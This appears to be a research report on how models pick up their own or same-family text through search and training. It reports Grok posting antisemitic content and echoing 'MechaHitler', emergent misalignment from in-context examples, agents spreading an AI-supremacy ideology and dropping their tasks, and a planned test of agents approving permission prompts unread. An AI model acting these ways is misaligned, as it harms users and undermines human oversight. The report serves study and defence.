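The best-known case of a model reading about itself involves Grok, which answers questions on X from its own account. Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions it receives with every request. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new prompt told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July the account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and embraced the name "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's replies that afternoon and deleted posts.

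xAI apologised late on 11 July. It blamed outdated code that, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes, had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". One of the instructions in that code was to follow the tone and context of the user's post. In the part of the statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI says this led Grok to prioritise staying in line with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. On this account Grok imitated text in its context because an instruction told it to. That text came from the thread Grok was replying to, so the search part of the loop played no role.

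Others doubt this is the whole explanation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls it a flimsy excuse, since Musk had openly promoted Grok as a political counterweight to ChatGPT. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read notes that a new prompt doesn't usually change a chatbot's whole personality, and suspects new training data contributed.

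xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. On 13 July Riley Goodside, an X user, asked its most expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, for its surname and no other text. It answered "Hitler" in five separate chats in a row. TechIssuesToday (2025) found that other users got the same answer, some of them from the ordinary Grok 4, while others got "Smith", "4" or "none". On 15 July xAI explained that Grok 4 has no surname, so it had searched the internet and picked up "a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'". xAI had trained Grok 4 to use certain tools, which it had not done with Grok 3, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

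#### Which version made the first posts

The posts of 8 July most likely came from Grok 3. Czopek attributes them to that version, which Grok 4 replaced a day later. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, adds that xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt, apparently because of the posts. Grok's account also blamed "an earlier model iteration", but a chatbot's description of its own version is weak evidence.

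Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, suspects that xAI had put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. According to Read, Walls reasons that the account answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk during the episode, and that Grok 4 later showed a similar tendency to consult Musk's opinions. This is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations. The name was own-model text when it reached Grok 4 if Walls is right, but same-family text if the posts came from Grok 3.

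#### Whose words Grok 4 retrieved

In either case, Grok 4 seems to have read mostly people's accounts of the posts. xAI called the source a meme, and it had been deleting Grok's original posts since 8 July, so a search would mostly have found screenshots, jokes and news coverage. TechIssuesToday also shows a screenshot of the reasoning behind one surname answer, which cites "Recent X posts" reporting that Grok 4 Heavy replied "Hitler" to the same question. Grok 4 was therefore also reading reports of its own answer, days after its release. People wrote those reports, but the name in them came from the model. Similarly, Bing's chatbot repeated Bard's false claim after reading articles about it.

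The case is good evidence that a claim about a model can return to it through search. Grok 4 came out the day after the posts, so it had probably not been trained on them. But nobody seems to have published a comparison with search switched off. TechIssuesToday also saw screenshots in which other chatbots and an earlier Grok gave the same surname.

The case is much weaker evidence about conduct. Grok 4 gave the surname as a one-word answer to a direct question, and it may have treated the surname as a fact to look up. Showing that it had taken on a role would require finding that instances that had read the meme also wrote more extreme replies on other subjects than instances that had not.

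An agent's stated opinions are a little closer to its actions. Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and told it to answer in one word. It searched for Musk's posts on the conflict and answered "Israel". In a run that another user posted, Grok 4 first searched X for Grok's own posts. It found no recent ones, so it searched the web for reports of Grok's stance and answered "Palestine". These are single runs, and chance may explain the difference. But in the second run, Grok 4 deliberately looked for what earlier instances had said, which makes a loop more likely than if such text only appeared in search results by accident.

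#### What xAI changed

According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI added a comment to the system prompt on 13 July saying that it did not want Grok to base its preferences on its developers' public statements, and that a fix to the model was coming. Two days later, xAI told Grok to form its own analysis and not to rely on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI.

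Willison quotes a second change, which tells Grok to avoid searching for questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences because "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". xAI later added "even when asked" to this instruction. The change breaks the loop at the retrieval step, but only for questions about Grok itself. It would not clearly protect an agent that finds a description of its own model while researching an unrelated topic.

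### When examples change unrelated answers

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behavior and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers first found it after training models on harmful examples, and later found that examples in a model's context could also cause it, with no change to the weights.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether it matters how text reaches the model. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of harmful advice, on either risky investments or extreme sports. In one condition, the advice appeared as assistant answers to a series of questions, followed by a turn for the model's own reply. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word as document excerpts. They asked the model 64 questions with each of ten sets of advice per subject, which gave 640 answers per condition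 and subject.

Claude Opus 4.8 rated 30.6% of answers misaligned after the investment examples and 0.6% after documents containing the same advice. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The difference remained on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, where the rates were 28.6% after investment examples and 1.1% after documents. For example, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support after the examples, but suggested learning the language gradually and building a community after the documents.

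A further test varied the presentation of one set of investment advice, with 128 answers per condition.

| How the advice appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers for the model to continue | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
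| The log, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

When Liu, Wang and colleagues paired the instruction to continue with safe documents of the same length, no answer was misaligned. Gemini gave misaligned answers only when it had both the harmful text and a reason to treat it as a pattern for its own replies. An agent normally receives a web page from search as material to consult, so these results suggest that reading a harmful page rarely changes how the agent behaves elsewhere. xAI's instruction to follow the tone of a thread would have created the riskier combination when a thread contained harmful text.

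Documents offer only partial protection. In a separate test with four page layouts and new questions, documents produced no misaligned answers in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, where the sports advice appeared as excerpts in a plain transcript layout, 11.4% of answers were misaligned. Agents that read logs of other agents' work may therefore be more exposed than agents that read ordinary articles.

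The effect also varies by model. Grok 4.1 showed it, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker one with false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. For Grok, the effect also depended on where the text came from. When it was instructed to continue the style of harmful replies in its own chat history, 35.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the replies gave investment advice, and 19.0% if they gave sports advice. When the same text came from a tool, the figure was below 2%. Gemini was affected about equally by text from either source.

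Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested actual retrieval. They mixed equal numbers of harmful and safe documents and had the system retrieve eight for each question. Harmful documents made up 26% of the retrieved investment items and 46% of the sports ones. On questions about investment, 1.0% of answers were unsafe when the system presented the documents as evidence, and 18.8% were unsafe when it told the model to continue their pattern. On questions about sports, the rates were 2.6% and 54.5%. On the full set of investment questions, 4.5% of answers were misaligned with the instruction to continue the pattern, compared with none without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In this experiment, retrieved text strongly affected advice on its own subject and had little effect elsewhere.

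The judge model, Claude, probably missed some misaligned answers. In a small check, a person rated as misaligned all 11 sampled replies in which Gemini had followed the instruction to continue, but Claude flagged only two. The same person found no misaligned answers among the sampled replies without that instruction, so the comparison between conditions holds even if Claude underestimated the higher rates.

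The advice came from public datasets, and the experiment did not vary who wrote it. The results therefore show how much a text's framing matters, but not whether agents respond differently to text written by their own model.

### When safe documents lead to unsafe answers

Retrieved text can also change a model's behavior when it contains nothing harmful to copy. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. Only 5.3% of the sets of retrieved paragraphs contained anything unsafe, and Llama still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when all five paragraphs were safe. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4% with safe paragraphs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hardly changed, from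 0.3% to 0.7%.

An and colleagues suggest that summarising sources is unlike the tasks in a model's safety training, so the model refuses less often and fills gaps from its weights. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports lower refusal rates for agents that search, across five models, and offers a similar explanation. Instructions such as "search the web" may steer a model towards completing the task instead of judging whether it should. Adding a safety prompt raised refusals only moderately.

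The results of *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), which used tighter controls, partly contradict this. The benchmark tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a set of documents including a page with the answer, pages on the same subject without the answer, and unrelated safe pages. The table shows how often three of the models answered correctly.

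| Model | No documents | Page with the answer | Related pages | Unrelated pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three automatic judges separately rated whether the answers were harmful. When given related pages that didn't contain the answer, three of the five models produced harmful answers at about their starting rate or below it. The rate rose slightly for Phi and more clearly for Qwen. Every model gave its safest results with unrelated pages, so a longer context alone doesn't explain the effect.

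The safe pages in both studies changed the models' behavior by changing the task. They contained no disposition to pass on. If an experiment only compares agents with and without a bad page, this effect can look like transmission of a disposition, so the experiment also needs a harmless page on the same subject as a control.

### Accounts of AI misbehaviour

A page that describes an AI system behaving badly could also lead a model to act that way, as the meme may have done with Grok's surname. The clearest evidence that such accounts affect behavior comes from training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on different mixtures of text about AI. It tested them on choices in which the misaligned option was tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. Adding accounts of misaligned AI raised the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, and adding accounts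 of well-behaved AI cut it to 9%.

That experiment changed the weights, so it can't show what happens when a finished model reads one such account through search. The nearest result for text in context comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues. When they labelled the harmful answers as other people's cases, the model gave one misaligned answer in 128. But those cases did not describe the conduct of the model reading them.

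Models take on roles their prompts assign. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B often answered as a human character after a role-play prompt, although it still identified itself as a language model when asked directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that a persona description could replace the harmful examples altogether. In both cases the description was part of the prompt, which models generally treat as more authoritative than a web page. None of these studies put a description of the model in a search result and then gave the model an unrelated task.

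### Goals that agents pass to each other

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, came closer to a loop between agents. They put six agents in one coding project, each with 30 turns, and gave one of them a system prompt containing an ideology and the aim of spreading it. That agent could only send messages. The researchers then checked whether the others had written the ideology into their memory files, which carry notes over to later sessions, and counted an agent as affected only if its file clearly advocated the ideology.

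Harmless causes such as protecting whales generally spread among agents whichever model they ran. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents set up a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their files. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In some runs the agents stopped working on their tasks to pursue it.

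This is the strongest evidence here that text from one agent can change what another agent does beyond a single answer, but the setting was unusually favourable. Another model had refined the starting prompts over several generations by keeping those that spread best, and the affected agent wrote directly to its colleagues. When it could reach only one agent, which then had to pass the idea on, adoption was low. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the system prompt made agents almost immune. The study apparently didn't test the same messages from another model or a person, so it doesn't show whether own-model text is more persuasive. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared messages joined one attack, but they communicated through a shared board, not a search index.

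### A test for own-model text

An operator can fill this gap by giving agents the same content from different authors and then observing them on a task that the content doesn't mention. The Quillmere maintainers could run this test in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a careless approval does no damage, and use a private search index to keep the pages off the web.

1. *Choose conduct that the logs record.* Here it is approving a prompt without opening its details. Each test prompt should ask for one permission that the task clearly doesn't need, so that careful reading makes a difference.

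2. *Write ten outlines.* Each describes a short tutorial in which an agent installs Quillmere and approves every prompt unread. Several outlines are necessary because a single page may be unusually persuasive. In the experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, the gap between examples and documents ranged from 11 to 41 points for different sets of investment advice.

3. *Produce three versions of each page.* The agent's own model writes one, another company's model writes one, and a person writes one without AI help. Keep the length similar, remove authors' names, and have somebody check that all three contain the same steps and claims. Also have the agent's own model write a careful twin, in which the agent in the tutorial opens every prompt.

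4. *Deliver the page through search.* Ask the agent to install Quillmere, and confirm in the log that it retrieved the page. Don't paste the page into the user's message, because Grok 4.1's results show that the channel can change the outcome.

5. *Give unrelated tasks in the same session.* One should be close to the page's subject, such as installing a different package. Another should be further away, such as handling a colleague's request for access to a file. Run the same tasks in sessions with no page at all.

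6. *Repeat with the page removed.* Save each session after the Quillmere task and continue it twice, once as it is and once with the page deleted and the agent's own replies kept.

With fifteen sessions per page, each version gets 150 sessions. Running all four versions both with the page left in and with it removed, plus 150 sessions with no page, takes 1,350 continuations. If agents normally approve 5% of prompts without reading them, about 140 sessions per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Sessions that share a page resemble each other, so the number needed is somewhat higher.

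### Reading the results

The invented figures below show the percentage of prompts that agents approve unread on the unrelated tasks, while the page is still in context.

| No page | Careful twin | Own model | Other model | Human | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | No large effect beyond the page's subject |
| 5 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 15 | Reading any such page makes the agent less careful |
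| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19 | 21 | The habit spreads, whoever wrote the page |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19 | 7 | The habit spreads through AI-written text |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 7 | The habit spreads mainly through own-model text |

Even if all three authors' pages have the same effect, own-model pages still matter when there are many of them, because they all carry the same habit. Only a clearly larger effect for own-model pages would show that a model is especially receptive to its own writing, and the maintainers should first rule out that its pages were clearer. They can have each model rewrite the other's pages and check whether the effect depends on the content or the wording.

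The sessions where the page is deleted show how the habit persists. If the rate falls back to 5%, the habit depends on the page staying in the context, and a system that drops old pages after each task would limit the damage. If the rate stays near 20%, the agent is probably continuing its own earlier approvals, which are still in the session. Deleting those as well should bring the rate back to normal, unless the agent has saved something in a memory file.

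A second round can separate the three effects by keeping the author the same and changing the form of the page.

| What the page contains | Result | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A command to approve the Quillmere prompt | Careless approval for Quillmere only | Following an instruction |
| A log of an agent approving prompts, with no command | Careless approval on unrelated tasks | Imitating an example |
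| A statement that the reading model approves prompts unread | Careless approval on unrelated tasks, but not when the statement names another model | Taking on a role |

If the statement has the same effect with another model's name in it, the agent is treating the description as an example of how AI systems behave, and its own identity matters little. The maintainers could also retest any version that has an effect, adding a system prompt that marks retrieved text as untrusted evidence. In the experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues, such a prompt cut misaligned answers from 40–56% to none out of 105 in each of four tests. Their attacks were fairly simple, and a true rate of about 3% could still produce none out of 105.

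A test that shows no effect needs the same caution, because with 150 sessions per condition it would usually miss a rise from 5% to 8%. Detecting a change that small would take more than 1,000 sessions per condition. A person should also read a sample of the sessions that the automatic check marked as careful, because an agent can open a prompt's details and still approve an obviously unnecessary permission.

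## Comparing the speed of search indexing with the speed of retraining

An error on a web page can reach a model in two ways. A search engine can index the page so that instances of the model retrieve it, or the developer can include the page in the data for retraining. Pedro Dias writes in Search Engine Journal that he used to expect AI-written text to do its damage through retraining, but he had the timeline wrong because errors already spread as fast as search engines crawl pages. Search is usually faster than retraining, but the difference depends on the delays in each, which range from an hour to more than a year.

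### From publication to first retrieval

The delay in search has four parts: the time it takes for somebody to publish the text, for a crawler to fetch the page, for the search engine to index it, and for somebody to ask a question that brings it up.

An agent can publish within seconds of writing, while a blogger may leave a draft for a week. Google tells site owners that crawling, the next stage, can take "anywhere from a few days to a few weeks". In Search Engine Land's *It can take hours to weeks for new content to be indexed*, Google's John Mueller gave a wider range of several hours to several weeks. Google can index news sites within minutes, according to the same article.

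A company that sells index tracking measured longer delays. In *Google Indexing Study*, Cariño reports that pages took an average of 27.4 days to enter Google's index. About 14% were indexed within a week and 65% within 30 days, and 21% later dropped out. The company counted from when a customer began tracking a page, which may have been some time after publication, so the real delays could be longer. But people may be more likely to pay for tracking when their pages have trouble getting indexed, so these figures may overstate typical delays. The company also checked 5,498 pages and found that Google had indexed the same share, 69%, of the AI-written and human-written ones. On sites written almost entirely by AI, an average of 45% of pages were indexed.

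Site owners can shorten the wait with IndexNow, a protocol for telling search engines that a page is new, changed or gone. IndexNow's *FAQ* lists Bing, Yandex, Naver, Seznam.cz, Yep and Amazon as participants, but not Google. WordPress, Wix and other publishing systems support the protocol directly or through plug-ins, so a blog may notify Bing without its author knowing. Madhavan, a Microsoft product manager, reports in the presentation *IndexNow* that half of the newly indexed pages people click in Bing's results came through the protocol. Bing warns, however, that a notification doesn't guarantee that a page will be crawled or indexed.

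The best-known figures for the whole path from publication to citation come from the marketing company Profound. Known & Cited's *AI cites you in 6.81 days, if everything else is already working* reports that ChatGPT or Claude cited half of about 900 new marketing pages within seven days and 90% within 37 days. Ephemeral Newsletter's *Clocking AI Citations* points out that the sample contains only pages that one of the two eventually cited. The figures therefore don't show how many new pages were never cited.

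Liu and colleagues did count failures. Across all three topics in their experiment, only 17.5% of the 1,004 answers collected in the first week cited one of the planted posts. Of the services that cited their invented concept, the slowest took more than five days. Once a service had cited a post about that concept, 62.9% of its later answers on the concept did so too. In a separate test, the researchers paid a vendor $14 to publish a fabricated research topic, and one service cited a vendor's page within an hour. That was a single purchase, so it shows that a citation can appear that quickly but is little evidence of how long one typically takes.

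AI answers can also pick up posts from a personal site quickly. In February the BBC's Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a post on his site that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. Dias reports that Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Liu and colleagues' WordPress posts, by contrast, went uncited. The difference may be that crawlers already visited Germain's site regularly, but neither account tests this.

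These experimenters all asked the right question deliberately, so their figures don't include the time it would take for an ordinary user to ask it. For a library as obscure as Quillmere, that could easily be the longest of the four delays.

### From data cutoff to release

To retrain a model, the developer stops adding web pages to the data on a certain date (the data cutoff), then trains, tests and releases it. A page that goes online even a day after the cutoff can only be included in the training data of a later model.

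*What AI Thinks About Your Brand Is Already Written*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, gives an idea of how long news can take to reach AI answers. Seer put questions to seven AI services for 52 days around the 2026 Winter Olympics. Five of them searched the web, and their answers reflected the skier Lindsey Vonn's crash on 30 January within hours or days. The answers from Claude and Meta AI, fewer than 1% of which cited sources, never did. According to their own answers, Claude's data cutoff was October 2024, some fifteen months before the Games opened, and Meta AI's knowledge was based on data up to 2023.

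A chatbot's statement about its own training cutoff is weak evidence. Anthropic also runs a search crawler for Claude, so Seer's result applies to the setup it tested, not to every Claude product. Still, a delay of more than a year between a page's publication and its effect on a model's weights is plausible.

A developer can train an existing model further on practice tasks or examples of good answers, then release it under a new name without adding any new web data. Counting releases therefore overstates how often new web text enters the weights. A better way to estimate the retraining cycle is to compare the data cutoffs of successive models, which developers often publish, and count a cycle only when the cutoff has moved.

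Even a newer training cutoff may be too early to include the previous model's text. Suppose a developer releases a model every 90 days and closes the training data for each one 120 days before its release. A model released on day 0 cannot influence its successor on day 90, because the successor's data closed on day −30. The first model's text can first appear in the training data of the model released on day 180, whose data closes on day 60.

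### Counting the cycles

If a search cycle takes five days, about the time between Grok's "MechaHitler" posts and its surname answer, and a retraining cycle takes 90 days, then 18 search cycles (90 / 5) fit into one retraining cycle. An error could pass from a page to a model instance to a new page 18 times before retraining fed it back to the model once.

Five days is a fast cycle, since it has to cover all four delays. A slow one might take about 48 days: a week for the blogger to publish, about 27 days for Google to index the page (Cariño's average), and two more weeks before anybody asks about Quillmere.

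| Case | Search cycle | Retraining cycle | Search cycles per retraining cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent publishes at once and search picks the page up the next day | 1 day | 90 days | 90 |
| The basic comparison | 5 days | 90 days | 18 |
| The same, but the text misses the next model's cutoff | 5 days | 180 days | 36 |
| Slow indexing and a rare question | 48 days | 90 days | 1.9 |
| Slow indexing and monthly retraining on fresh web data | 48 days | 30 days | 0.6 |

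The search cycle is as long as the retraining cycle only if indexing is slow, people ask questions infrequently, and the developer collects new pages, trains, tests and releases a model within a month or two. Frequent releases are not enough if they reuse old web data. The slow rows still matter for data voids, because people rarely ask about obscure topics, which makes each search cycle longer.

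A model can retrieve and read its own text roughly eighteen times before its replacement arrives. The old model's pages then count as same-family text, and the new model may cite different pages. Foundation, a marketing firm, reports that the share of ChatGPT's citations going to third-party sites jumped to 96% after the GPT-5.5 update in May.

The count gives only the number of opportunities. The number of affected instances depends on whether each cycle adds or loses copies.

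### What passes through training

The best-known worry about training on AI-written text is model collapse, in which models lose quality as they learn repeatedly from the output of earlier ones. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2024 research that drew attention to it. Shumailov and colleagues found that each new model concentrated more on common patterns and lost rare ones, partly because a limited sample of text contains few rare ones. If this continues long enough, the output becomes nearly identical whatever the prompt. Dohmatob and colleagues reported that as little as 1% model-written data can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

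Much of the evidence for collapse came from small models and crude ways of generating text, so *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested two more capable open models, the versions of OLMo-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then trained further on them. The smaller model's average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how the text was generated. The larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6.

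As a control, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on a billion tokens from the original training collections. The smaller model improved and the larger one stayed at about its starting score, so further training itself did not cause the decline. Keeping only the more predictable texts, or only the less predictable ones, did not produce an improvement. The researchers call the result "collapse", but a loss of one or two points after three rounds is slow, and a developer who ran the same tests before release could notice it. They also caution that much larger commercial models may behave differently.

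In that experiment, the model wrote all the new training text, whereas the web mixes human and model writing. Keisha and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on data that was 25%, 50% or 100% model-written. With 100%, factual accuracy fell within the first few rounds. With 25%, it held for much longer before falling. Before its output broke down altogether, the model still answered in the right format but got more of the facts wrong, which a fluency check would miss. When the researchers restricted the training text to the subject of the test, accuracy fell about fifteen times more slowly. Their experiment covered one small model and five school and general-knowledge subjects.

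The 25% condition is only superficially similar to the 23.6% of web pages that Visokay and colleagues estimate contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. Their figure includes lightly edited pages and the output of many different models, and developers filter what they collect. Developers also tend to add new text to old data, while the harshest experiments replace the old data with the new. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues proposed accumulating both to avoid collapse.

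Model collapse is a general loss of knowledge rather than the spread of one particular error, but the two may be connected. If rare knowledge disappears first, a retrained model would know even less about Quillmere, invent package names more often and depend more on search results. Retraining would then add new errors to the search loop, although neither experiment tested this. Training can also pass on specific content, including dispositions, as *Alignment Pretraining* found with accounts of misaligned AI.

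### How far each channel reaches and how to undo it

The Quillmere tutorial affects an instance only if a search retrieves it. Changed weights affect every instance of the new model, including those without a search tool. But a single page is a tiny part of the training data and may have no noticeable effect on the weights, while the same page can determine the answer when a search retrieves it in a data void.

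Retrieved pages often drop out of answers without anyone removing them. Foundation cites data from Writesonic, a company that sells marketing software, in which 44% of cited pages appeared in AI answers once and never again. The others lasted a median of 11 to 15 days, or two to three of the five-day cycles above. How long a page lasts probably depends on its subject, with an old installation guide more likely to stay in answers than an old news story. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that 61% of the dated pages cited for time-sensitive questions were less than 30 days old, compared with 32% for all questions.

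Deleting a page takes longer to affect chatbots' answers than its owner might expect. Site owners can use IndexNow to report deleted pages so that participating search engines can drop them. But in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 20 websites, questioned 18 chatbots about them, and found that taking a site offline did little to stop chatbots from using its content once search engines had indexed it. Blocking crawlers at that stage was also largely ineffective. Some chatbots answered from copies that they or a search company had stored. The operator of an affected agent can act faster by excluding the page's address in the agent's own search tool.

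Correcting a framing takes longer than correcting a fact, even with search. Seer found that one in five factually correct answers still used the expected story three weeks after events had contradicted it.

An error in a model's weights remains even if every page that caused it is deleted. The developer can go back to an earlier version, mask the error with an instruction (as xAI did when Grok 4 was consulting Musk's opinions) or retrain the model, which involves at least training, testing and release. Researchers have also developed unlearning methods, which try to remove specific effects of training. Keisha and colleagues note that these can recover some of a model's ability to follow instructions after training on synthetic data.

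### One page in both channels

AI companies use separate crawlers for search indexing and training. According to Ephemeral Newsletter, OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search, GPTBot collects them for training, and ChatGPT-User may fetch a page in response to a user's request. Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, ClaudeBot and Claude-User have the same respective roles. A site owner can use robots.txt to allow one crawler and ask another to stay away, though some crawlers ignore these requests.

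Suppose the Quillmere tutorial goes online on 1 March. OAI-SearchBot fetches it on 3 March and GPTBot on 10 March, and by 12 March an instance has repeated the wrong command to a user. In April the blogger corrects the page, and over the next few weeks the search engines update their copies. GPTBot's copy still contains `quillmere-tools`. If a model released in October is trained on that copy, its instances may suggest the wrong name with search off, six months after the correction. Some of their answers will end up on new pages, which search can then retrieve. The maintainers might conclude that the search engines had not picked up the correction, although the search channel had worked properly.

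Public archives can also preserve the old version. Common Crawl, whose archive is often used as training data, visits pages less and less often if they rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). A correction to a tutorial that has stood unchanged for two years may therefore take a long time to reach the archive.

A false claim can also spread to other pages before its source disappears. Futurism, drawing on a report in Nature, describes how a team led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström uploaded two fake studies in 2024 about "bixonimania", an invented skin condition. Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were discussing it as real. The short delay suggests that they found the claim through search, because retraining rarely works that fast. Both studies have since gone offline, but peer-reviewed papers had begun to cite them, and those papers can reach models through either search or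 retraining. Because people wrote the original falsehood, the case illustrates the routes a false claim can take, not a model rereading its own text.

### Timing a loop from logs and page dates

An operator who has an agent's logs and its website's server logs can time a cycle directly. The invented record below follows a documentation page written by the Quillmere maintainers' agent. The page contained a wrong command, and a maintainer approved it without noticing the error.

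| Day | Event | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The page goes online and the site notifies IndexNow | Publishing log |
| 2 | Bing's crawler fetches the page | Server log |
| 3 | A daily test search with the agent's own tool first finds it | Test log |
| 4 | GPTBot fetches the page | Server log |
| 10 | A user's question leads the agent to retrieve it | Retrieval log |
| 10 | The agent repeats the command in a public reply | Publishing log |

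The cycle took ten days, with three spent on indexing and seven on waiting for a question. At that speed, nine cycles would fit into 90 days. GPTBot's visit shows that OpenAI had a chance to collect the page for training, but it doesn't show that any model learned from it.

Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots' crawlers identify themselves as ordinary browsers, so AI crawlers may have visited a site even if its server logs show none. To detect these crawlers, they show every visitor different invented details, such as a fictional person's home town. If a chatbot later gives one of those towns, its information came from the copy shown to that visitor. The maintainers could do this on a separate test site, since contradictory details in their real documentation would confuse users.

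Google can crawl pages on the same site weeks apart. When Express Writers, a content-writing firm, checked its site on 13 July, Google had crawled the homepage that day, a second page eight days earlier and the newest page about 27 days earlier. The maintainers should therefore record dates for the exact page that contains the error.

On other people's sites, the printed date often shows the latest update. Seer Interactive's *Content Recency's Impact on AI Visibility in 2026* (2026) examined 4,124 pages cited by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity that gave both a publication date and an update date. Of these, 72% were less than a year old by update date, but only 42% by publication date. If an investigator mistakes the update date for the publication date, an error that has been circulating for three years can look like one that came back within a week.

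Publication dates also help separate the channels, because a page that first went online after a model's data cutoff can influence that model only through retrieval. For an older page, the investigator still needs to compare results with search on and off.

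## Calculating whether the loop grows or dies out

An error can pass through the search loop about eighteen times during one retraining cycle, and the number of affected instances may rise or fall each time. Which of these happens depends on the reproduction number, R. Epidemiologists use it for the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Here it is the average number of further instances that one affected instance affects through text it publishes, and it is the product of four factors:

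R = w × i × r × a

- *w* is the average number of pages with the error that an affected instance publishes, including pages that people post from its answers.
- *i* is the fraction of those pages that the model's search engine indexes.
- *r* is the average number of other instances of the same model that retrieve each indexed page while it stays available.
- *a* is the adoption rate, the probability that an instance which reads the page repeats the error.

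An instance counts as affected if it repeats the error in an answer, on a page or by running the command itself. Each affected instance produces w × i indexed pages. Multiplying by r gives the number of readers of those pages, and multiplying that by a gives the number of readers that become affected. If any factor is zero, there is no loop.

### Growth below and above one

Suppose one instance gives the wrong package name for Quillmere. On average it affects R others, each of those affects R more, and the nth cycle produces Rⁿ new cases. The total number of cases is

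T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Everything after the 1 is R times the whole sum, so T = 1 + R × T. When R is below 1, this gives

T = 1 / (1 − R)

At R = 0.5, one case leads to a total of two, including itself. The total is five at R = 0.8 and twenty at R = 0.95. Above R = 1, the total has no mathematical limit, and new cases multiply until readers or queries run out.

Over 18 cycles, R = 1.5 multiplies the number of new cases about 1,480-fold (1.5¹⁸), while R = 0.8 reduces it to about 2% of the starting number (0.8¹⁸). A modest difference in R therefore determines whether an error is widespread or almost gone by the time the next model is released.

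### Two worked cases

The values below are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Factor | Assistant that seldom publishes | Agent that publishes on every run |
|---|---|---|
| w, pages per affected instance | 0.02 | 1 |
| i, fraction indexed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r, own-model readers per indexed page | 20 | 30 |
| a, adoption rate | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.02 | 3 |

The assumed i is close to the 45% that one index-tracking company found for sites written almost entirely by AI, and both values of a are within the range measured for false facts in earlier tests. The values of r are not based on data, because apparently nobody has published a count of how many instances of a model read a page that the model wrote.

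For the assistant, a w of 0.02 means that one affected answer in fifty ends up on a public page. A hundred errors then lead to about two more, and the chain stops there. For the agent, one error leads to 3 new cases, then 9, then 27. After 18 cycles the formula would give 387 million new cases, which is far too many for a library as obscure as Quillmere.

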